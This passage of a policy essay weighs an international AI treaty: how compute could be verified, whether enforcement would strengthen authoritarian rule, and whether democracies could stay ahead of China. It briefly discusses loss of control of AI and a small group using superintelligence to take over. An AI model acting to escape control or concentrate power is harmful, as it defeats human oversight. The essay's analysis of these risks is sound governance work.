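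Russia's record under New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, is more encouraging. In the treaty's first year, each country carried out 18 on-site inspections, the maximum allowed, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They agreed to stop inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the central limits, according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative fact sheet.

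New START took effect in 2011, and the United States did not accuse Russia of violating it until early 2023. Even then, the State Department thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. But confidence faded without inspections. Steven Pifer, an arms control specialist quoted by Kelemen (2023) for NPR, warned that the longer they were halted, the more people would doubt that the treaty could deter cheating. By January 2025, the State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no binding cap on the two countries' strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

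McBride and Thierer's "never" is therefore too strong. Moscow cheated massively on a treaty without inspections but seems to have largely kept one that had them. However, governments mostly sign limits they can accept, and Russia may not have badly wanted more than 1,550 deployed warheads. A government could be far more tempted to build superintelligence in secret than Russia was to exceed that limit.

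### Do autocracies break more promises?

Political scientists have compared democracies and autocracies across many agreements, with mixed results. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that non-democratic states were more likely to violate their alliance commitments when war came. So were major powers, a finding that applies to the United States as well as China. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached a different conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), arguing that shifting public opinion and changes of government can make it hard for a democracy to keep an old promise.

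Courts may matter as well as elections. Beth Simmons's *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000) found that governments with a strong rule of law at home were more likely to keep their legal commitments to the International Monetary Fund. Dictatorships also differ from one another. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks's *Making It Personal* (2014) found that those dominated by a single leader were more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Xi has concentrated much more power in his own hands than his recent predecessors did, so this finding may be increasingly relevant to China.

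On balance, this research gives some reason to expect worse compliance from China, but not enough to assume that China would cheat. It also mostly concerns promises that governments break openly, such as promises to defend an ally, whereas a data centre that violated a treaty would be useful only while it stayed secret.

### How others could check

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors have to make sure that known chips are used within the rules, that new chips go to monitored facilities, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

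New chips are probably the easiest to deal with because few factories make the most advanced ones. Scher estimated, somewhat speculatively, that about three factories produce nearly all the main processor components. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if that tracking failed.

Records of existing chips are less complete. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always reveal where it is.

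Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. The most thorough audits, with short-notice visits and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could use similar checks to enforce its export controls, which would test the checks before a treaty depended on them. It describes video inspections of data centres as relatively established, and surprise requests to return a chip as novel.

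Counting chips does not show how they are being used. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent methods of checking. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think the technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

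In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also found that most methods would take years to develop, although engineers might design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in under two years. They are still hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If inspectors can't trust what a chip reports, they can inspect the data centre in person. But more access makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off worse. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on intrusive visits, which a secretive government is especially likely to refuse. Better devices could ease the problem, as the missile sensor did in the 1980s.

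Whistleblowers could expose a secret project of any size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests secure channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. These would help less in China, where a scientist who contacted foreign inspectors would be taking a terrible risk. Still, a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet programme, and Iraq's hidden weapons work came to light after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Secrets do get out of closed states, but inspectors could not have planned on either defection.

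| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | If dangerous AI needs less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and factory monitoring | Who owns existing chips and where new ones go | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for existing ones | Still useful for new chips, but small losses matter more |
| Data centre inspections | How many chips a declared site has | Available now, but labour-intensive | Still useful, with more sites to visit |
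| Devices in or attached to chips | What declared chips are doing | Mostly needs research and testing | Still useful at declared sites |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | Large undeclared data centres | Available now for large sites | Much less effective |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Available now, with uncertain results | Fewer people and fewer traces to find |

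### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

As compute requirements fall, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. If the requirement halved every year, a system that took 100,000 chips to train when the treaty began would take about 3,000 chips five years later.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips would fail first. Satellites and other methods can find most large data centres when nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones are hard to tell apart from ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep even a fairly large one secret. Their estimate of what satellites can find is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

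The research ban in MIRI's draft could slow the fall in compute requirements, but it would be very hard to check. Scher, who helped write the draft, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including interviews, international search warrants and AI systems that review a company's code. But experiments that use the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips are effectively undetectable, and Scher reports that developers produced around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with that little compute.

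Two things make the problem somewhat easier. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers eventually need more compute, which is easier to notice. Scher also thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch. Monitoring them would raise concerns about freedom, however, and as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal it.

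Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to 1% to 10% of its previous level, mostly because companies and investors tend to obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government that ordered its own scientists to continue. A secret training run on 100,000 chips is in some ways like a missile factory, which other countries have a good chance of finding. Secret research on algorithms is more like the Soviet laboratories, which needed little space and could pass for civilian science.

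### Does a treaty need trust?

Many supporters of a treaty accept that both China and the United States might cheat if they could. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable agreement should make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that both governments prefer to comply. She used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, where officials cannot assume that everyone is honest. Scher and Thiergart call the approach "distrust and verify". It is a good answer to the claim that authoritarian governments can't be trusted, but only a partial answer to the claim that they are harder to catch, because the treaty would need more access or better technology to make up for that difference.

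Wagman proposes that governments agree on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research done by AI systems, and slow down when they appear. This may be easier to negotiate than a permanent limit. But it would be harder to verify, because the signs would appear inside companies, and a government that wanted to continue would have a strong reason not to report them.

Major powers would also need to trust each other enough to accept mutual verification, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues. It suggests that they begin by sharing the locations of major data centres and information about their AI systems' capabilities. If the United States later found a large Chinese site missing from the list, it would have reason to doubt China's disclosures before giving up any of its own AI development.

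Finally, members have to be willing to use the powers a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other government has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever requested such an inspection.

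## Would enforcing a treaty strengthen authoritarian rule?

Some opponents of a treaty worry that governments would use their enforcement powers too eagerly, including against people who had nothing to do with dangerous AI. Even if democracies wrote the whole treaty, officials would have to track chips, inspect data centres and stop forbidden projects. Critics describe three ways this could strengthen authoritarian rule. Monitoring of chips and researchers could grow into surveillance of everybody. People with other aims could take control of a powerful international enforcement body. And a settlement between Washington and Beijing could guarantee the Chinese Communist Party a permanent share of control over superintelligence.

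### Belrose's case against a global pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a strong version of the objection in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought governments were unlikely ever to agree on a global pause, but that if they did, the global institutions enforcing it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny", which she regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. Most of her essay is about a pause in only some countries. She refers readers to Matthew Barnett, who wrote for the same online debate, for the argument about tyranny.

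When a critic pressed her in the discussion of her essay, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause actually worked. She put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at only 1% to 2%. The critic, who favoured negotiated limits on AI, replied that "working" could mean a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. The critic added that the world had contained nuclear weapons fairly well without a global government. Belrose thought an ordinary treaty might be enough, but that a pause would very likely need global governance.

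These probabilities are personal guesses, but they help show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, and permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The treaty would then be worth having if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than eight percentage points. An increase of three points would not rule it out, but an increase of 30 would, even for many people who fear AI far more than Belrose does. Her 30% to 40% is the total chance of tyranny with a treaty, so it has to be compared with the chance without one.

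*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* takes a milder position. It accepts some export controls and rules that make chip sellers identify their customers, but argues that stricter controls carry greater risks. How strict the controls would have to be depends largely on how much compute dangerous AI needs.

### From data centres to ordinary computers

Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a long pause would become steadily harder to enforce. From an estimate of the human brain's computation, he infers that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with only about 10^24 FLOP. A brain that performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 30 years to perform that many. About 60 H100 chips at half capacity could do so in one year, and Barnett put the cost in 2023 at around $1 million. The upper limit in MIRI's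 draft treaty is also 10^24 FLOP.

The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that even if an international ban raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, continued progress might cancel the increase within a decade. Better algorithms would make training even cheaper, and he thinks stopping research on them would require global monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. He concludes that governments could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades only by building "a global police state", though he is uncertain.

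The long fall in hardware prices is well documented. The brain estimate is much weaker evidence, because it suggests what may be physically possible but not when anyone will achieve it. The last step in Barnett's argument is conjecture, since governments might abandon a pause they found too expensive or too oppressive to enforce. The argument also applies much less to a ten-year slowdown than to a fifty-year ban.

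He also gives examples of restrictions that outlasted their original purpose. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. But scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Temporary bans sometimes become permanent, but these cases are not evidence that banning one technology leads to surveillance of the whole population.

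Scher and colleagues share Barnett's concern about falling compute requirements. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a system that took 100,000 chips to train would take only about 16 eight years later, the most their draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

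Their proposed research ban is largely meant to prevent this. If, as Scher guesses, a ban would leave 10% of the present effort or less, and if progress slowed in proportion, the eight years would become at least 80. That calculation is crude, but it shows why the ban matters so much to their plan. Under the ban, governments could leave home computers alone, but they would have to keep track of AI researchers instead. A government that already imprisons people for what they publish would gain an internationally approved reason to watch its computer scientists.

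| If dangerous AI needs | Governments would have to watch | People mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of advanced chips | Chip factories and large data centres | Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers |
| Tens or hundreds of advanced chips | Small data centres and sales of used chips | Many businesses, universities and researchers |
| A few powerful home computers | Consumer hardware and what people run on it | Almost everyone |

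The world is still close to the first row for frontier models. *Introducing Plan A*, published on Scott Alexander's blog, says that most AI chips are in giant data centres and reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips.

### Alexander's defence of chip regulation

Several people called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. Alexander answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that trained models would publish basic information about their work. Eventually, the American or the Chinese government would be able to halt the chips remotely.

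Alexander compares this to how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit them, and pharmacists record each sale in a database. He thinks the rules infuriate doctors and patients, but they have not produced a police state, and a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He guesses that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th.

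Alexander also points out that some controls already exist. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers, vouch for the physical security of their customers' customers, and send chips to an independent laboratory for testing. He knows of nobody who both warned that Plan A would destroy human freedom and objected to these rules.

The comparison with Xanax is good evidence that a government can regulate a few factories without policing everyone else. But Alexander also mentions cocaine, and the ban on it led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. A Xanax factory is a large business with a lot to lose, while smugglers can move cocaine through almost any neighbourhood. AI chips resemble Xanax as long as a handful of companies make them and only large clusters are dangerous. If a few home computers were also dangerous, enforcing a treaty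 would be more like enforcing the cocaine ban.

Alexander thinks that point is far away. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run across multiple locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. But Plan A anticipates trouble if production of consumer hardware nearly doubles, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments might then cap production and make manufacturers trade permits, or require them to redesign consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

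Some of his readers found that more alarming than the rules for data centres. One did not want a computer that restricted what its owner could do with it. Another asked how engineers could make a chip that ran video games but not AI, since both depend on the same kind of mathematics. A third predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would then widen the definition until it covered nearly every computer. Other readers replied that AI chips are already quite specialised, and that regulators often set arbitrary limits, such as how many rodent hairs are allowed in apple butter. A legal limit is easier to defend while AI chips differ greatly from ordinary ones, and nobody can guarantee that they still will in the 2030s.

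Alexander himself concedes that Plan A has a different drawback. After 2030, it would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In return, it would make developers publish their research so that companies in several countries could build comparable models. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the duty to publish. He notes that governments or market forces may end open-weight development anyway, but a treaty would give governments another reason to do so.

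### Could officials read what people ask AI?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) focuses more on the danger of what inspectors would see inside data centres. Plan A would give governments physical access to the data passing through developers' chips, in readable form, to check how the chips were used. The AI Futures Project expects people to rely on AI for almost everything by then, including business and politics. A government with that access could read a company's plans or an opposition party's strategy.

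Plan A would protect some users by forbidding companies to keep their conversations. According to the critique, full protection would cover computing equivalent to at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The equivalent of another 100 million chips would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none, so about a millionth of the total would be fully protected. The plan also has no mechanism, according to the critique, to stop the American or Chinese government from dropping the privacy rules and keeping the access.

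One of Plan A's authors accepted that the two governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but thought surveillance would be even worse under most of the alternatives. The author also said the plan would still work with a much larger share of private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. This suggests two of the features that most alarm critics may be optional.

In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that the American government could in theory already monitor conversations on companies' servers. Another replied that the government can currently compel companies to hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, so direct access to the hardware would be a substantial escalation. This difference matters a great deal in a country with independent courts. Chinese officials face few legal obstacles, so direct access would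 probably change less in China than in the United States.

### Who would control the enforcers?

Barnett expects that a lasting pause would need something close to a world government. Any country that broke away could become enormously rich, and he compares this temptation to the one that keeps tax havens in business despite repeated efforts to close them. It might take a war to force in countries that refused to join. The comparison is only partly convincing, because other countries can tolerate a tax haven but would probably respond much more strongly to a project they believed could kill everyone.

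Nuclear agreements are a closer precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their nuclear sites without having come to govern any country. There is good evidence only of narrower misuse of inspections, as when the United States used UN inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence. But the nuclear agency cannot turn off a country's power stations. An AI authority that could shut down the data centres on which whole economies depended would be much more useful to anyone who wanted to coerce other countries.

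Plan A is meant to avoid creating such an authority. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says that the deal has no global central planner. The United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power, but would lose their own by doing so. The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before they escalate that far. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to ban a training method if the United States does too.

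If a treaty creates no strong central body, there is none to capture, but the most powerful governments make the decisions. Under MIRI's draft, China's leaders would hold half the seats on the executive council from the start, so they would not need to capture it.

### A permanent share for the Communist Party

Séb Krier, who worked on AI for the British government in 2018, calls the proposed bargain a "Yalta Conference 2.0", after the 1945 summit at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the future of Europe. Many people associate Yalta with the abandonment of Eastern Europe to Soviet control. Krier suspects that the proposed bargain would end badly for Taiwan.

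The fear of lock-in applies to governments as well as territory. Authoritarian rulers need soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. Rulers with obedient superintelligent systems might no longer need these people. If a treaty guaranteed China access to such systems, the Communist Party could become impossible to remove, and the American government might protect the arrangement rather than risk a confrontation.

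A commenter on the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that any plan that avoids concentrated power has a nearly identical version that leaves the power with the people who carry it out. The commenter said governments strong enough to adopt the first would have every reason to adopt the second, and asked why China would agree to Plan A with its privacy rules rather than without them. One of the plan's authors replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments that included real democracies would be far better than a single dictator. The critique's author doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, because China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it.

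The commenter has identified a real incentive, but governments may not act on it. The argument also applies to nearly every plan that powerful people would have to carry out, and the commenter exempted only Plan S, the stricter alternative to Plan A. We can only guess whether a superintelligence could keep a regime in power forever, since nobody has built one or knows whether it would obey.

The danger also differs between the treaties. Plan A is supposed to end in superintelligence, with access spread across several countries. According to Alexander, its authors predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. China would almost certainly be one of those countries. Under MIRI's halt, no government would have a superintelligence to entrench itself with while the halt lasted. The problem would return when the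 halt ended. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions might be a globally monitored development project, and the United States and China would presumably have the most say over who ran it.

Sammy Martin, an AI governance researcher, complains that people who fear an AI race tend to play down the threat from authoritarian states, while people who see that threat tend to assume that alignment will be fairly easy. He treats the size of the threat and the difficulty of alignment as separate questions. If either democracies or China had to control a dominant AI system, he thinks democracies would clearly be better, but on current evidence he still does not favour racing. On his view, a permanent share for China could be a serious drawback of a treaty without being enough reason to reject it.

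### How power could concentrate without a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the centralised AI infrastructure and tracking of researchers in their proposed agreement, but they see "far greater authoritarianism risk" in the present course. If a private company built a superintelligence that followed its instructions, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with very little public oversight. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* also warns that, for some months, a small group or even one person might command the world's only superintelligences and be able to use them to take over the world.

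Alexander expects the winning company's government to become involved. The two might gradually merge, the government might seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government. Some evidence already suggests that a democratic government can take control of AI quickly. Alexander recounts that in 2026 the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model because it feared hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. The ban, which may have been sensible, required no treaty. Plan A adds that a president could commandeer an AI company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to cut off its revenue.

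Krier answers that past horrors have come more often from the state than from commerce. He therefore sees little benefit in moving control from companies to governments, and says that Plan A's verification is designed to catch countries that break the deal, not to prevent abuse by governments. Plan A argues that verification would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would see how developers trained their models. That could help expose a model that a developer had secretly trained to serve one ruler, but it would not help a dissident whose conversations the police were reading.

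No one has good evidence about whether a treaty or a race would carry the greater risk of dictatorship. MIRI's comparison also matters less to its own case than it first appears, because its researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including any would-be dictator. The danger that a company or president would use superintelligence to seize power matters most to people who, like Belrose, expect AI to do what its owners want. Her low estimate of the risk from misalignment gives her more reason than MIRI's researchers have to fear whoever wins the race.

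## Could democracies do better by staying ahead?

Treaty sceptics have proposed three main alternatives to an agreement. Democratic governments could extend their lead and negotiate from strength. The companies most worried about misalignment could use the time their own lead gives them for safety research. Or each major power could threaten to sabotage any rival project that came too close to superintelligence.

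### From Amodei's "entente" to pacing

Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the first strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei called this an "entente strategy", a term he borrowed from the think tank RAND.

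*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a further stage, in which AI overcomes censorship and better-educated Chinese citizens bring about democracy themselves. China's leaders would therefore be accepting economic benefits from a coalition that hoped to end their rule. Smaller autocracies, which have less chance of competing, might find the offer easier to accept.

*A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes a January 2025 passage in which Amodei defended export controls by comparing two futures. If China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought this temporary lead might become lasting, because AI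 systems could help build better ones.

By September 2026 that process had begun, and it worried Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI was advancing drastically faster and could outrun people's ability to control it. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this was possible and compliance could be verified.

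Amodei doesn't want democracies to slow down by more than their lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him arguing that if they did, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He argues that these projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and that if they survived those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

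Amodei (2026) repeated the main points in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the new channel for reporting AI incidents. Shultz reports that in a television interview in September, the only treaty Amodei would call probably achievable was a ban on using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism.

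Amodei's position has moved towards that of treaty supporters. In 2024 he expected rivals to come to terms after losing, whereas he now wants some cooperation during the competition. But his limit on slowing down is hard to reconcile with his claim that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. If democracies lead by less than that, they can't take the extra time unless they lengthen their lead or get China to slow down too.

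### How large is the American lead?

A country can be ahead in one kind of AI and behind in another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that an American model might solve the hardest mathematics problems while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by enabling a cyberattack that the victim can't detect or recover from.

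For a slowdown, the most relevant gap is the one between frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. That is close to the six months that MIRI's researchers had suggested. Both estimates predate the acceleration that Amodei describes. Outsiders can also usually compare only released models, so an unreleased model in either country could make the true gap quite different.

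There is some evidence that the gap is narrowing. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were catching up rapidly through unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic may have good evidence, because it knows who is sending unusual numbers of questions to its models. But it also competes with Chinese open-source models, as a researcher at Tsinghua University pointed out in Stan's article, and would benefit from restrictions on them.

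The American advantage in compute is probably larger. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in compute and mainly had to avoid squandering it. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the counts depend on the definition of a data centre. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor the government could control. Chips may matter even more as AI systems take over research, because they determine how many such systems a company can run at once.

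*America First Meets Safety First* gives a less optimistic view of how long the advantage can last. It accepts that export controls have slowed China's progress but argues that they only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. Its main example is DeepSeek, whose researchers got excellent results from a limited number of chips. If so, democracies should plan how to use a temporary lead.

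### How much safety work fits inside a lead?

Suppose American companies think they are six months ahead and stop improving their models in order to work on safety. Each month of safety work shortens their lead by a month. They also have to judge their rival's progress from outside, and if they have overestimated the lead by three months, they have only half the time they thought.

| Months spent on safety | Margin if the lead is six months | Margin if the lead is really three months |
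|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 |

A company that planned five months of safety work, with one more month in reserve, would see its rival catch up after three. It would then have to abandon the last two months of work or fall behind.

The table also assumes that the rival keeps working at its old speed. If AI tools doubled the pace of its research, it could make up six months of progress in three, even if the original estimate of the gap was correct.

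Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This seems right for short delays. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which would use up about 8% of a six-month lead. A year's delay for alignment research would be longer than that lead.

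### Companies that pause together

Scott Alexander's "Plan C" is the fallback if governments don't agree on a pause. The companies most concerned about alignment would get as far ahead as they could, then move their staff and computing power to safety work. They would release the result "at the last possible moment", as Vitalik quotes the plan, before less careful companies overtook them.

Staying ahead would work only if the careful companies lead, know roughly how far behind everyone else is, and stop even when it requires a large sacrifice. A few months of alignment work must also make a real difference. Researchers might get more done in those months than in several earlier years if AI systems do much of the work, but they would be relying on systems they had not yet shown to be aligned.

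In September 2026, a joint slowdown briefly looked more plausible than ever before. Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's first essay the day it appeared. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models that month. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence's capabilities, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that the essay gave government no role and proposed no means of enforcement.

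*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what the companies would still have to settle. They need a common standard for slower development, which might restrict capabilities, computing power or the share of resources that goes into new systems. Someone has to check compliance, perhaps evaluators working inside each company. The government may also have to remove legal obstacles, because competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to hold back a product as collusion. Leicht thinks almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses.

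The lead over China could become irrelevant if one American company refused to cooperate with the others. If the cooperating companies were six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of that company, they could spend only one month on safety before it overtook them. Only a law could reliably make the company join, and Leicht reported in September that Trump had shown no interest in one.

American companies may be able to slow down for longer than their lead suggests. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. *America First* suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones. If that dependence is strong, American companies acting together might achieve almost as much as a global agreement, and sooner. The essay describes this as speculation. Chinese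 companies might also do more original research once they had less to copy.

### Does racing make the danger worse?

The most direct objection to trying to stay ahead is that a race could cause the loss of control that people hoped to prevent by winning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects progress to be too fast, and the systems' work too complex, for people to understand what they have built. If he is right, the United States beating China might only determine which country loses control first.

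Defenders of a lead reply that a developer far in front can take precautions without being overtaken, which is harder in a close race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives this some theoretical support. In their model, teams race to build AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. When one team is much more capable than the others, it can win while still taking precautions, so the danger falls. The danger rises with more teams and with more hostility between them. The model therefore supports having a wide lead, but not every attempt to get one. If the United States speeds up and China matches it, the lead stays the same size and both become less careful.

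Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that his company can influence others' safety practices more when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place or a tie for first, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent.

The same reasoning persuades people in China to keep going. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his speciality within about a year. Liu says that if he slacked off, other companies would develop the technology anyway, so he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His post shows how an American attempt to stay ahead can motivate the people it is meant to outpace, though one researcher's post is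 not evidence of what China's government thinks.

Some American enthusiasm for racing may also be self-interested. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to promote military partnerships and lighter regulation. Officials therefore have reason to examine the companies' claims closely, but those claims may still be true. Many people with no commercial interest in AI also worry about an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI.

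Bauschard sees a further inconsistency. Amodei warns that people may lose control of AI, but when he discusses China he seems to assume that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. Amodei could reply that both outcomes are possible and that he wants to guard against both. But the two fears point to different policies, because the overall pace of AI development matters most if the main danger is disobedient AI, while who leads matters most if the main danger is obedient AI in Chinese hands.

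### How a lead could disappear

A lead in software can be hard to keep. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. A spy who copied a frontier model's weights would get the result of months of training. The thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model and to train the next one, so the American advantage in compute would keep some of its value.

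Companies can also give away much of their lead legally, by publishing research or releasing the weights of a strong model. Amodei proposes better security and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial problem that Amodei has presented as a threat to national security. Either way, if a company paused for several months without first improving its security, its rivals might close most of the gap using the company's own work.

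A very large lead carries a different danger. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. They might prefer a dangerous confrontation now to permanent weakness later. *Before parity* describes a milder possibility, in which Beijing deploys adequate AI widely, from barracks to factories, and tries to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages.

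Chinese leaders would probably risk invading Taiwan only if they believed powerful AI was both near and decisive. An invasion could do them great harm whatever happened with AI, and it might destroy the factories that make the chips China wants. But believing this about AI would also make them more willing to negotiate. American officials who try to convince Beijing that superintelligence is close should therefore have an offer ready, or they may increase Beijing's fear without providing a peaceful way to relieve it.

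### Deterrence by sabotage

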